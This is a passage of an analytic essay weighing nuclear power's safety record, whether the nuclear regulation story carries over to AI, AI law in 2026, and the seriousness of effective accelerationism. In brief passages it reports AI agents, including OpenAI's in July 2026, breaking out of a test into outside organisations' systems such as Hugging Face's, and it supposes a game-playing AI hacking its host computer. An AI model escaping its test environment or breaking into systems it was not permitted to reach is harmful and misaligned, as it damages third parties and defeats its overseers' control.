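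In a 2024 working paper, Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang made estimates that are further removed from direct observation. They compared the growth of nuclear power before and after Chernobyl and concluded that the accident had left the world with 389 fewer plants, nearly all of them in democracies. They estimated that each plant would have saved more than 800,000 years of life by reducing air pollution, for a total of about 318 million years.

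Reactor openings did slow after 1986, but both steps of the calculation probably overstate the loss. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978, so openings there would have fallen sharply even without Chernobyl. The figure of 800,000 years of life per plant also seems too high. At Europe's death rate from coal power, a one-gigawatt reactor that runs for 40 years prevents about 7,800 deaths. If each victim of air pollution loses ten years of life, that comes to 78,000 years, about a tenth of the paper's figure.

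The most speculative estimates are in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, where Lang (2017) considered what would have happened if the industry's early growth had continued until 2015.

In his more modest scenario, the world keeps opening 30 gigawatts of reactors a year, as it did in the mid-1980s. They replace coal and prevent 4.2 million deaths and 69 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. In the other scenario, construction keeps accelerating as it did from 1960 to 1976. Reactors replace all the world's coal power by 2000 and most of its gas power by 2015, preventing 9.5 million deaths and 174 billion tonnes of emissions. Those 174 billion tonnes would have warmed the planet by about 0.08°C, based on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate of warming per tonne.

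Lang took his rate of 60 deaths per terawatt-hour of coal power from a web page by the blogger Brian Wang. That is defensible as a world average, since many countries have dirtier plants than Europe. With the European rate, his modest scenario would prevent 1.7 million deaths instead of 4.2 million.

His assumptions about growth are harder to defend. In the early years, American construction costs fell by about 23 per cent each time the world's total nuclear capacity doubled. Lang extends this trend to 2015 and gets a cost of $349 per kilowatt, even without any extra reactors. The actual cost was about $3,900. But part of the early fall came from the move to commercial reactors, which the industry could make only once, and from manufacturers selling plants at a loss. Even the cheapest American reactors of the late 1960s cost roughly twice as much as Lang projects, and a plant at his price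 would still need a great deal of steel, concrete and labour.

Lang replies that no physical law prevented costs from falling, and that they kept falling in South Korea. In the published version of his article, *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates; Disruption and Global Benefits Forgone*, he adds that over half a century the cost of flying in America fell by about 27 per cent each time air travel doubled. He also cites France, which got three quarters of its electricity from reactors by 1989. France shows that a rich country can build reactors very quickly, but Lang concedes that replacing all the world's coal power is unlikely.

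He also notes that his fast scenario agrees with forecasts from the 1970s, but utilities badly overestimated demand in those years, so the agreement is weak support for the scenario.

A rough calculation for the United States gives a more believable number. Suppose that without the rise in costs, utilities had finished 50 more one-gigawatt reactors, fewer than half of those they cancelled, and that these had replaced coal from 1985 to 2005. At 194 deaths per reactor each year, they would have prevented about 194,000 deaths. If regulation was responsible for half of the missing reactors, it accounts for nearly 100,000 of those deaths. The number of reactors and regulation's share are both guesses, but that many deaths would make the rules of the 1970s among the more harmful mistakes in American regulation, unless they prevented a comparable disaster.

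### Does dirty air have a safe level?

Many people who quote these death tolls reject LNT for radiation, yet the calculations for coal rest on a similar assumption. Most of a coal plant's victims are spread among millions of people who each breathe slightly dirtier air, and researchers estimate the deaths by multiplying a tiny extra risk by a very large population. If small doses of pollution were harmless, the toll from coal would fall too.

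The evidence for the assumption is better for air pollution than for radiation. In 2017 Qian Di and colleagues reported that, among about 61 million Americans aged 65 and over, death rates rose by 7.3 per cent for every 10 extra micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air. Among people whose air was below 12 micrograms, the American legal limit at the time, the increase was 13.6 per cent. Other differences between clean and dirty places might partly explain these figures, but they show no sign of a safe level in the range that ordinary people breathe.

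That is the relevant range for coal, because a new plant adds smoke to air that is already polluted. The estimate therefore only requires that a little more pollution does a little more harm at today's levels, and it would hold even if very low levels were harmless. No study has provided equivalent evidence for very small doses of radiation.

Someone can therefore accept the deaths from coal and still doubt LNT, but the case for reactors doesn't depend on doubting it. Kharecha and Hansen used a nuclear death rate that assumes LNT, though they think it's too high, and coal's death rate was still almost 400 times as high.

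### What a defender of strict rules can reply

Nuclear power's low death toll under strict rules doesn't show how many people it would have killed under lax ones. The reactor at Chernobyl had no containment building, and its chain reaction sped up when it lost cooling water. American regulators would not have licensed a power station like that. Part of the core melted at Three Mile Island, but the containment held. A defender of the rules can fairly say that the low death rate is partly their achievement, so it is not a reason to relax them.

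The strength of this reply depends on how much more dangerous nuclear power could have been. To match coal's death rate in Europe, reactors would have had to kill about 2.4 million people by 2021. That is roughly 40 accidents as deadly as Chernobyl under the highest LNT-based estimate, which is 60,000 deaths. Even with quite careless regulation, nuclear power would probably have been safer than burning coal without scrubbers. Its margin over gas or modern coal plants is much smaller, since four or five such accidents would have made it as deadly as they are.

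The reply is also stronger for some rules than for others. A containment building prevents the worst releases for a small share of a plant's cost, whereas the changes that regulators ordered during construction cost far more for the safety they added. Nobody has worked out how many deaths each rule prevented, so we can't say exactly which ones America could have done without.

Supporters of nuclear power also have reason to want strict rules, because an accident can stop reactors from being built. Makarin, Qian and Wang estimate that Chernobyl killed far more people by discouraging construction than by releasing radiation, and this would still be true if their figure for deaths from lost construction were ten times too high. A more relaxed regulator might have made reactors cheaper for a decade, but also allowed an accident that ended the programme.

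Electricity statistics also leave out the risk of nuclear weapons. Countries that build reactors train nuclear engineers, and some acquire plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, which can also make material for a bomb. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Kharecha and Hansen left such risks out because they are too uncertain to quantify.

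Building more reactors could still have raised the risk of nuclear war enough to matter. If Lang's modest scenario had raised the chance of a nuclear war that killed 100 million people by 4.2 percentage points, the expected deaths would have cancelled all 4.2 million lives saved. That is a big increase in risk, but not an absurd one if reactors had spread to dozens more countries. It has little bearing on the reactors missing from the United States, because the country already had thousands of nuclear warheads.

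## Whether the nuclear case carries over to AI

Accelerationists often use the history of nuclear power as a warning against overregulating AI. They argue that nuclear power was safe and useful, but exaggerated fear led governments to impose rules out of proportion to the danger, and the public lost cheap, clean electricity. They think AI resembles nuclear power in the ways that matter, so governments that regulate it out of fear will repeat the mistake.

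From the New World's newsletter essay *The Enemies of Progress* makes the comparison most bluntly. It says that "nuclear Doomers" promised sensible guardrails and produced "a de-facto ban" in the form of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and that activists with hypothetical fears now threaten AI in the same way. Marc Andreessen makes the connection more loosely. In Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024), an interview at his firm's summit, he joked that the NRC "guarantees" America won't build 1,000 reactors, and he worried that professional licensing and teachers' unions would "basically outlaw" AI in medicine and education. According to The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind*, the belief that a central authority can foresee a new technology's risks was wrong about nuclear power and is "even more disastrously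 wrong" about AI.

The argument's account of nuclear history is partly right. Reactors saved many lives where they replaced coal, and changing rules made American reactors much more expensive, although weak demand did more to end orders for new ones. But even if the account were entirely right, it would show only that governments can over-regulate a useful technology. It supports a conclusion about AI only if the two technologies are alike in the relevant ways.

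### Where AI resembles nuclear power

People have expected enormous benefits from both technologies. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission expected reactors to supply more than half of America's electricity by 2000, but they have supplied about a fifth since the late 1980s. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives these figures and argues that the shortfall was not a disaster. Someone who heard in 1978 that America would build hardly any new reactors for decades might have expected a war or an economic collapse, but other industries kept growing and daily life continued.

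An accelerationist can reply that AI differs from other industries because it could speed up research in all of them. That may be true, but it's a reason to think AI is unlike nuclear power, so the nuclear case can't support this reply.

The benefits lost with nuclear power are also easier to measure. When a utility didn't build a reactor, it usually burned coal instead, and coal smoke kills people at a roughly known rate. The closest parallel in AI is the driverless car. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, nearly all in crashes involving human drivers. If a self-driving system crashes less often, researchers can use accident records to estimate how many people die because of a delay in introducing it. Nobody can make such an estimate for the cures that a future AGI might discover. The nuclear comparison therefore works better for particular uses of AI than for the general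 systems that e/acc most wants to speed up.

The public fears both technologies. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident, opened 12 days before the accident at Three Mile Island. In *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI*, the policy writer James Pethokoukis quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who argues that decades of dystopian films taught people to fear AI, whereas they had no such fear of the internet when it arrived. More than half of Americans favour a pause, according to Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that 56 per cent of voters in one exit poll at the November 2026 elections called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data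 centres.

The argument works only if this fear is exaggerated, which polls can't show. Most nuclear engineers thought the public overestimated the danger of reactors, and the death rates have largely proved them right. But many of the people most worried about AI are building it. A reader commenting on *The Enemies of Progress* objected that its "dangerous fringe" includes pioneers "at the very core of AI". These experts may be wrong, but it is hard to dismiss their fear as ignorance.

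A few large companies dominate AI, and some of AI's critics think those companies want rules that would keep out competitors. Fortune (2023) reported that Andreessen compares those companies to Prohibition-era bootleggers. "Baptists" sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, while bootleggers supported the ban because they would profit from illegal liquor. Goldman describes how this could get worse. The cost of complying with rules drives out small companies, the survivors become so powerful that regulators feel pressure to intervene again, and the new rules drive out more companies.

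This is a real danger, but nuclear power is an odd example of it. American utilities and reactor manufacturers lost orders and money as the rules tightened, and much of the business went to coal. The federal board that once set air fares is a better example, because it protected existing airlines from new ones. The bootlegger argument also applies to Andreessen, since he invests in AI companies that rules might burden.

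Pethokoukis adds that bad rules are hard to undo. He complains that Congress has made only small changes to the National Environmental Policy Act in half a century, and gives the example of the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, which was held up in the 1970s to protect a small fish called the snail darter. The example supports his point less than it seems to, because opponents used a different law, the Endangered Species Act, and Congress exempted the dam in 1979 so that its builders could finish it.

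Governments have also reversed some AI policies quickly. In January 2024 Andreessen worried that President Biden's executive order on AI would let about 15 agencies claim authority over the technology. President Trump revoked the order a year later, on his first day in office.

Changing the rules also does less damage when a product can be changed quickly. A new requirement could force a utility to rebuild part of a half-finished reactor, while an AI company can often retrain or restrict a model within months. A sudden rule could still ruin a small AI developer, but it wouldn't usually waste a decade of construction.

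A repeat of nuclear power's troubles in the 1970s is more likely for data centres than for AI models. Data centres, like nuclear plants, are large, expensive buildings that depend on local permits and borrowed money, and their neighbours often oppose them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Chernobyl was close to the worst possible reactor accident, and its death toll, though disputed, was limited. If an AI catastrophe could kill all eight billion people, even a one in 130,000 chance of one would mean as many expected deaths as a Chernobyl that killed 60,000. So under the break-even rule, a very small reduction in risk can justify a delay.

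People disagree about whether AI could do anything of the kind, and nuclear history can't settle the question. People exaggerated the danger of reactors, but to know that they are doing the same with AI, we would already have to know that the danger of AI is small. Accelerationists who start from the nuclear case therefore assume what their opponents deny. Likewise, anyone who compares AI to the atom bomb assumes that the danger is great.

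Engineers also understood reactors much better than anyone understands AI. They could calculate how a chain reaction would respond if the core got hotter or lost water, and could estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Even so, they struggled to estimate the risk. In 1975 a study for the NRC led by Norman Rasmussen put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 for each year a reactor runs. American commercial reactors had run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years when the core at Three Mile Island partly melted. If the estimate was right, the chance of a melted core by then was under 5 per cent. The industry may have been unlucky, but the study had probably given too little weight to confused operators.

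Nobody can make even a flawed calculation like this for an advanced AI system. Developers train a model on data and then test it to find out what it does, because they can't yet reliably work out its behaviour from its internal structure. An accelerationist may fairly object that regulators don't know enough to write good, detailed technical requirements. But this is a poor objection to testing, because testing is how anyone would learn enough to write better rules.

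AI also spreads more easily. A reactor stays in one place, and its owner can shut it down if it turns out to have a fault. A company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so checks before release are more valuable for open models than for products that stay under their maker's control. But it's also harder for one country to restrict AI alone, because developers elsewhere can carry on. This is a better argument against national rules than any from the history of reactors.

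AI Impacts thinks people overestimate how easily research moves abroad. Most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities that are hard to replace, so a country that suppresses the industry in its own cities may slow progress worldwide. Frontier AI also depends on advanced chips that very few companies can make. It's much easier to stop an invention than to stop people copying it, so on this view a country that leads in AI has more influence now than it will later. However, American utilities gave up on reactors that had stopped being profitable, and stopping an industry that expects enormous profits would be much harder.

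Governments dealt with nuclear weapons separately from the safety of power plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire them, and international inspectors check that civilian fuel doesn't go into bombs. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission could therefore concentrate mainly on accidents. But the same AI model can serve both defenders and attackers, so an AI regulator would have to deal with accidents and weapons together.

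The history of weapons control gives some support to those who want to restrain AI. AI Impacts counts about ten countries with nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them, and no world government was needed to keep the number that low. This is evidence against Guillaume Verdon's fear that only a global tyranny could hold AI back. The history of biological weapons is less encouraging, since the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them and secretly kept developing them.

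### Accidents as the enemy of acceleration

Another reading of nuclear history gives accelerationists a reason to support safety rules. On this reading, accidents did more to stop nuclear power than caution did. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima frightened people so much that statistics about the harm from coal could not offset the fear, and governments held the industry back for decades. An AI disaster could have the same effect, so anyone who wants AI to keep advancing should accept moderate rules now to prevent one.

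David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California San Diego, says in KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?* that Three Mile Island shattered public confidence "more than anything else". He may be right about confidence, but American utilities had already stopped ordering reactors before the accident.

The argument is stronger for the later period, when American regulators added requirements to half-built plants, and for other countries. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. Germany's closures came after Fukushima. These decisions directly followed disasters, and in each case the industry would have gained from preventing the accident, even at considerable cost.

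The same reasoning also implies that people who want AI stopped should oppose moderate rules and hope for a frightening accident. That would be reckless, since nobody can choose how bad the accident would be.

Nuclear companies concluded that they depended on one another's safety, and after the Three Mile Island accident they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its experts, many of them on loan from one company, inspect the plants of another. In the Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), Victor argues that the institute succeeded because it concentrated on learning about risks and left punishment to the government. He wants the leading AI companies to create their own version, starting with a small group in the United States.

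Victor sits on the institute's advisory board, but there is independent evidence that the plants improved. American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and around 90 per cent by the early 2000s. Mergers and competition also contributed to this improvement. The institute also worked alongside the NRC, which could shut a plant down. Victor says that companies police themselves partly because they fear something worse from the government, and that the American government may have lost the ability to make AI companies afraid. If so, his proposal for AI lacks a threat that helped the institute succeed.

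Critics of early regulation reply that rules written before an accident can also tighten. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for the government to test the most advanced AI models. Dean Ball, who had earlier advised the Trump administration on AI, warned that it was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime", according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. He also objected that the administration was keeping details of the system secret.

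Nuclear history supports Ball's worry. The Atomic Energy Commission required licences for commercial reactors from the start, and costs rose sharply before any American commercial plant had a serious accident. The early rules did not stop regulation from steadily tightening, or prevent the accident at Three Mile Island.

The most harmful nuclear rules were those that changed while a plant was under construction. A government could avoid this with AI by fixing the requirements for a model when training begins and adding new ones only if it discovers a serious danger, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later limited its own power to order changes. But people learn about AI so quickly that rules fixed at the start of training could be out of date by release. Still, an accelerationist has more to gain from rules that stay the same during a project than from having no rules until a disaster.

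### AI law at the end of 2026

Much of the case for acceleration assumes that governments already over-regulate AI or soon will. In an interview for AEI, a free-market think tank, Bronwyn Howell described a precautionary approach under which a company may release a product only if it can guarantee the product will cause no harm, or only in narrow ways it has already tested. The interview presents this as an accurate picture of AI regulation so far, but it does not match the law on frontier models.

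The European Union has the strictest general law on AI. Since August 2025, companies offering general-purpose models there have had to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order the company to withdraw a model. But companies don't need the Commission's permission to release one. Chisholm (2026) acknowledges in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* that Europe has started to loosen the law before all of it applies. Rules for high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants, won't take effect until December 2027 at the earliest.

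In the United States, most AI lawmaking happens in the states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, many of them on narrow subjects such as faked images. The association also estimated that replacing state laws with a national standard would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035. As Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out, that figure depends on the association's assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so if state laws don't slow adoption much, nearly all the benefit disappears.

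The state laws on frontier models mostly require companies to explain what they are doing. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will make the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois legislators passed a stronger bill, SB 315, which requires independent auditors to check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but not whether the plan is good enough.

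Congress has passed no comprehensive law on the safety of frontier models. In September 2026, the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord promising internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The White House has also worked against some state rules. A Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A state House committee passed it without dissent, but it died in the state Senate after the administration called it "an unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

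Companies kept increasing their enormous investment in AI during 2026, and AI agents broke into outside organisations' computer systems, in several cases while their developers were testing them. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that rules are already stifling the industry. But high investment doesn't show that the industry is safe from future rules, since American utilities were ordering reactors in large numbers just before orders collapsed.

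Nobody has yet measured the costs and benefits of the new AI laws well enough to say which of them, if any, are over-regulation. Accelerationists have better evidence about the laws that may come next. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold majorities in both houses of the new Congress. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would require developers of the largest models to report incidents and undergo independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Its Democratic co-author is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stay in force. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, though it would override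 state laws.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have made the proposal closest to a ban. It would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Trump could veto any of these bills, and the new majorities are too small to override him without Republican votes.

### Regulating uses instead of the technology

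Andreessen would instead regulate what people do with AI, not the technology itself. He points out that a company already needs the FDA's approval for a drug, whether or not AI designed it. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, takes a similar view of hacking. OpenAI's models were involved in an attack on his company in 2026, yet Townhall reports that he said existing laws on cyberattacks largely suffice if governments adapt and enforce them. Strict rules could hurt his business, which depends on open models, but the attack also gives him more reason than most people to want protection.

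This approach works well when a person uses AI to do something already illegal, but less well when nobody intended the harm. American hacking law generally requires that someone meant to gain access without permission, and a company whose agent breaks into a computer during a test may not have intended that. Some members of Congress want to change this, and Crowell & Moring describe two bills that would let victims sue the developers or operators of AI agents for hacking incidents.

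Lawsuits would also come too late for a worldwide catastrophe. And if the danger arises while a company is building or testing a model, there may be no customer and no use to regulate.

Supporters of regulating how AI is used often appeal to older technologies. In an essay on the lessons of history for AI, Brookings says that governments regulated the rates and worker safety of railways, but not their tracks and switches. But Congress did regulate railway equipment. An 1893 law required trains to have power brakes and automatic couplers, because workers who joined the cars by hand often lost fingers or were crushed. Railways continued to expand for two decades after the law passed.

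### Aircraft

John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, prefers the example of aviation. In a passage that *Cochrane's Law* quotes, he asks whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rules for a Boeing 737 without killing the industry. The regulator obviously could not have, since nobody in 1910 knew what a 737 would be. He concludes that governments should usually wait until they have seen a technology's side effects and can judge the costs and benefits.

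Governments did wait before regulating aircraft, though not for long. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and in 1926 Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which led to federal pilot licences and aircraft inspections. Much of the industry wanted the law because crashes were frightening away customers and investors. Airlines grew enormously under increasingly strict safety rules. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight had fallen from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines and navigation caused part of the decline, but investigators also studied each crash and regulators made airlines act on the findings.

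The rules didn't ruin aviation, partly because manufacturers build many copies of each aircraft and can spread the cost of approval across them. Regulators also tend to apply new design rules to new types of aircraft, and order changes to existing ones mainly when they find a specific danger. AI is more like aviation than nuclear power in how widely developers can spread the cost of approval. A $100 million safety review of a model with 100 million users costs a dollar per user. A small developer could not afford such a review, which is a good reason for laws like the FRONTIER Act to cover only the largest models.

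Aviation also shows the risk of relying on companies to check themselves. The US regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the work of approving the 737 MAX. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, and the regulator grounded the model for 20 months. The accident-backlash argument fits this case well, because more careful approval would have cost Boeing far less than the crashes and the grounding did.

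Cochrane's method and Zack Korman's hope that people will learn from AI's failures both depend on people surviving the early failures. A crash in 1910 usually killed only the pilot, so engineers could learn from many crashes before aircraft carried hundreds of passengers.

### Modified crops

Genetically modified crops are a better example for accelerationists than reactors. *The Enemies of Progress* calls the fear of them a baseless panic, and the evidence on food safety largely supports this. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed hundreds of studies and found no sign that the modified crops on sale were more dangerous to eat than ordinary ones. In a 2014 analysis, Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that adopting such crops had on average raised yields by 22 per cent and cut chemical pesticide use by 37 per cent.

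The best-known loss comes from the delay of Golden Rice. Scientists announced it in 2000 as a way to prevent vitamin A deficiency, which blinds and kills many children in poor countries. The Philippines did not approve it for commercial planting until 2021, and a court there blocked it again in 2024. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay had already led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of life in India.

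As with nuclear power, regulation probably explains only part of the loss. The first version of the rice contained too little of the nutrient to help much, and scientists didn't publish an improved one until 2005. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that breeders were still struggling to produce a version that yielded as much as the varieties farmers already grew. Wesseler and Zilberman's figure therefore probably overstates the loss opponents and regulators caused, although even a tenth of that figure would be a serious loss.

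Modified crops also show how countries can learn from one another. American and Argentine farmers planted them widely from the 1990s while most of Europe held back, so Europeans could see the results before deciding. Critics can fairly fault European policy for mostly ignoring the reassuring evidence. But Europe could safely wait for that evidence because a bad harvest in Argentina would not have destroyed farming in France.

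### Choosing a precedent

People have drawn opposite lessons from nuclear power. Cochrane lists it among the technologies whose dangers people dealt with as they appeared, although reactors needed licences from the beginning. *The Enemies of Progress* describes it as an industry that regulators destroyed. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that a former safety lead at OpenAI wants companies to release AI models with the redundancy and slow planning of a nuclear plant. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, also tells AI companies to learn from the nuclear industry.

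Comparing AI only with nuclear power leaves out technologies that governments regulated too little or too late, such as leaded petrol and asbestos. A fair comparison would include those as well as overregulated technologies such as Golden Rice. Pethokoukis prefers to compare AI with the internet of the 1990s, which American regulators mostly left alone and which brought great benefits, but nobody thought an early website could kill large numbers of people.

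AI is also too varied for a single comparison. A data centre resembles a power station in many ways, while a medical model that has passed clinical trials is more like a new drug. An AGI that could improve itself and act on its own has no close precedent. Someone can consistently oppose a county's ban on data centres, want hospitals to adopt a proven diagnostic model quickly, and refuse to let a company build an AGI without outside inspection.

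## Whether the movement is serious

People who call effective accelerationism unserious may mean that its members are joking, that they argue carelessly, that they are in it for the money, or that nobody with power listens to them. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because someone can be sincere but careless, or can profit from a sound argument.

### Jokes and beliefs

People understandably take e/acc for a joke. Guillaume Verdon, posting on Twitter as Beff Jezos, described it as "a memetic optimism virus", "a form of spirituality" and "not a cult". He told Forbes about his part in a "Keep AI Open" rave, where posters carried the American gun owners' slogan "Come and Take It" with pictures of neural networks and graphics chips in place of guns. In the same interview, he said that anyone who creates an ideology in the age of social media has to "engineer it to be viral".

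Some of Verdon's defenders play the movement down too. In *Thot Police*, written after Forbes revealed Verdon's name, Mike Solana of the newsletter Pirate Wires called him a benign "yay technology" guy. Solana has also described e/acc as a funny meme and not even a movement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter and fears that AI could kill everyone, replied that e/acc is more than a meme because its supporters write manifestos, name enemies and ask people to put badges of loyalty in their profiles.

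People can joke about things they believe, and the gun posters are a good example. In his 2026 interview with Steve Hsu, Verdon argued in earnest for a right to computing power similar to the right to bear arms. He also designed his message to spread, but that is not evidence that he is insincere. Churches and charities choose their slogans carefully too, and most of the people who choose them believe in the cause.

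The sacrifices someone has made for a belief are better evidence of sincerity. According to The New Atlantis, Verdon left a job at a large technology company, sold his car, moved back in with his parents and took out a loan to start his own business, for which he bought $100,000 worth of graphics processors. Founders often make such sacrifices in the hope of getting rich, so these are stronger evidence that he believed in his technology than that he believed in the will of the universe. But he has also kept making e/acc's main claims under his own name since Forbes revealed his identity, though he could easily have stopped if he had only been joking. Marc Andreessen has been publishing optimistic essays about technology since 2011. Both men almost certainly believe the core of what they say.

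It is less clear what other people mean when they put "e/acc" in their profiles. In late 2023, Mowshowitz used online surveys to estimate that only about 15 per cent of them would accept human extinction if acceleration led to it. He thinks Verdon would accept it, although Verdon said in 2026 that he hopes people and AI will live in symbiosis. Surveys of this kind are unreliable, but the result is believable. Most people who adopted the label probably liked technology, disliked being scolded about it and never endorsed the founders' views on what should replace humanity.

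### Whether they answer objections

Verdon has faced critics in public more often than his reputation suggests. In 2023 he and his co-founder bayeslord appeared on Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* with Nathan Labenz, who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. The programme covered objections and the case for AI safety for nearly half an hour. Verdon debated Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, in early 2024 and Vitalik Buterin in March 2026. But Mowshowitz wrote in December 2023 that Verdon had backed out of a debate with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and refused one with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

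The debate with Leahy lasted almost three hours and is the best record of how Verdon handles a determined critic. Leahy tried to establish that some technologies are too dangerous to build, and then to argue that advanced AI might be one of them. His first example was a device that could trigger "false vacuum decay", a hypothetical event in which space collapses into a more stable state and destroys everything in its path. Verdon took a long time to agree that a ban could sometimes be right.

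Leahy also asked whether a movement that wants to maximise free energy ought to want such a collapse. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, by a viewer who places himself between the two camps, treats this as a cheap trick because it would discredit any goal. Someone who wants to stop AI progress could be accused of wanting everyone dead, since that would stop it too. A commenter replied that stopping AI is a means to an end, whereas Verdon presents growth as the end itself.

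The commenter is right about the difference. A person who values something only as a means has a reason to stop pursuing it when it no longer helps, which he lacks if he values it for its own sake. So it matters a great deal whether Verdon values growth as a means or for its own sake. According to Mowshowitz's notes, *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, Verdon briefly said during the debate that growth and free energy are not the only things he values. That was the right reply, and it answers the false vacuum objection. It also means that nobody can rank civilisations by their energy use alone. Yet in 2026 Verdon was again proposing to maximise captured energy, so Leahy's objection apparently did not change his theory.

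Leahy and Verdon spent surprisingly little time on the danger from AI. In the chapter list for the recording, *Showdown between e/acc leader and doomer*, the chapter on existential risks and planning begins more than two and a half hours in and lasts about nine minutes. Leahy argued that people who keep rolling dice without stopping to remove the bad faces will eventually roll a catastrophe. Verdon answered that better policies and institutions would be needed at some point, but that it was far too early. When Leahy asked how anyone would know the right time, Verdon said only that he didn't think it was now.

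"Not yet" is a reasonable answer from someone who can say what would change his mind. The viewer between the camps agreed with Verdon about the timing, but said he would want to slow down if an AI told to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft hacked the computer it was running on instead. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Their developers had given them a hacking task, so this was less surprising than the viewer's example, but it is similar enough that anyone who said "not yet" in 2024 should explain why it doesn't count as a reason to slow down. Verdon had not said what would change his mind, so nothing that happened in 2026 could show that he was wrong about the timing.

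Mowshowitz described three versions of Verdon after the debate. The first is thoughtful and admits complications, and he asked Leahy excellent questions, many of which have no good answers. The second switches between a modest claim and a much bolder one, defending the modest claim when critics attack the bold one. Mowshowitz found the third version, the one on Twitter, cruel and dishonest. Soon after the debate, Verdon accused Leahy of calling for violence. Leahy had been explaining that societies limit competition and that the state enforces those limits, by force if necessary. Mowshowitz thought the remark was clumsy in that setting, but it is an ordinary description of how law works, and Verdon had raised no serious objection to it during the debate.

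Mowshowitz is an opponent of the movement, and the viewer whose views fall between the two camps thought Leahy performed worse than Verdon. That viewer also thought Leahy wanted an easy win and that both men were posturing. But readers can check Mowshowitz's account of the accusation of violence against a transcript. Verdon can argue carefully but often chooses not to, particularly in front of his largest audience.

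### A philosophy or a mood

Several critics think e/acc contains little philosophy to argue with. The philosopher Vincent Lê, quoted in Science and Culture Today's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), says that Nick Land's ideas have reached technology culture "in distorted and partial forms". According to Lê, Land set out to attack human self-importance, whereas e/acc's writers gave his story a happy ending. People can borrow part of a theory, but they should justify what they change, and neither the founders nor Andreessen offers much justification.

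Molly White complains in Citation Needed that effective accelerationism and effective altruism can each justify almost anything a believer wants to do. If AI might one day cure every disease, or kill everyone, any present harm looks small. She thinks this helps AI companies, because arguments about a distant superintelligence draw attention away from badly paid workers who label data, from biased algorithms and from artists whose work the companies use. Both camps tend to neglect these harms. But governments can deal with more than one problem, and even if talk of extinction helps AI companies, that has no bearing on whether AI might kill everyone.

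Émile Torres, a philosopher formerly in the longtermist part of effective altruism, treats the quarrel between the two movements as a family dispute. Many people on both sides hope that digital minds will spread through the universe, and they differ mainly over whether AI will turn out well if nobody intervenes. This is a fair account of the founders of e/acc and some of their opponents, though not of the many people who simply don't want to die. It is also an odd reason to dismiss the quarrel, because whether AI is dangerous is an important question even among people who share the same hopes.

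Nadia Asparouhova made the best case for the movement in her New Atlantis essay. She calls e/acc a "cultural mirror" and doesn't claim that it has a developed philosophy. In her account, technology workers lost confidence in the late 2010s, when the public turned against social media companies, and many came to feel ashamed of their work. Some concluded that the best thing a technologist could do was prevent harm. E/acc told them that building things was honourable. She considers this an overdue correction and part of a wider turn towards difficult physical problems such as nuclear energy, aerospace and biotechnology.

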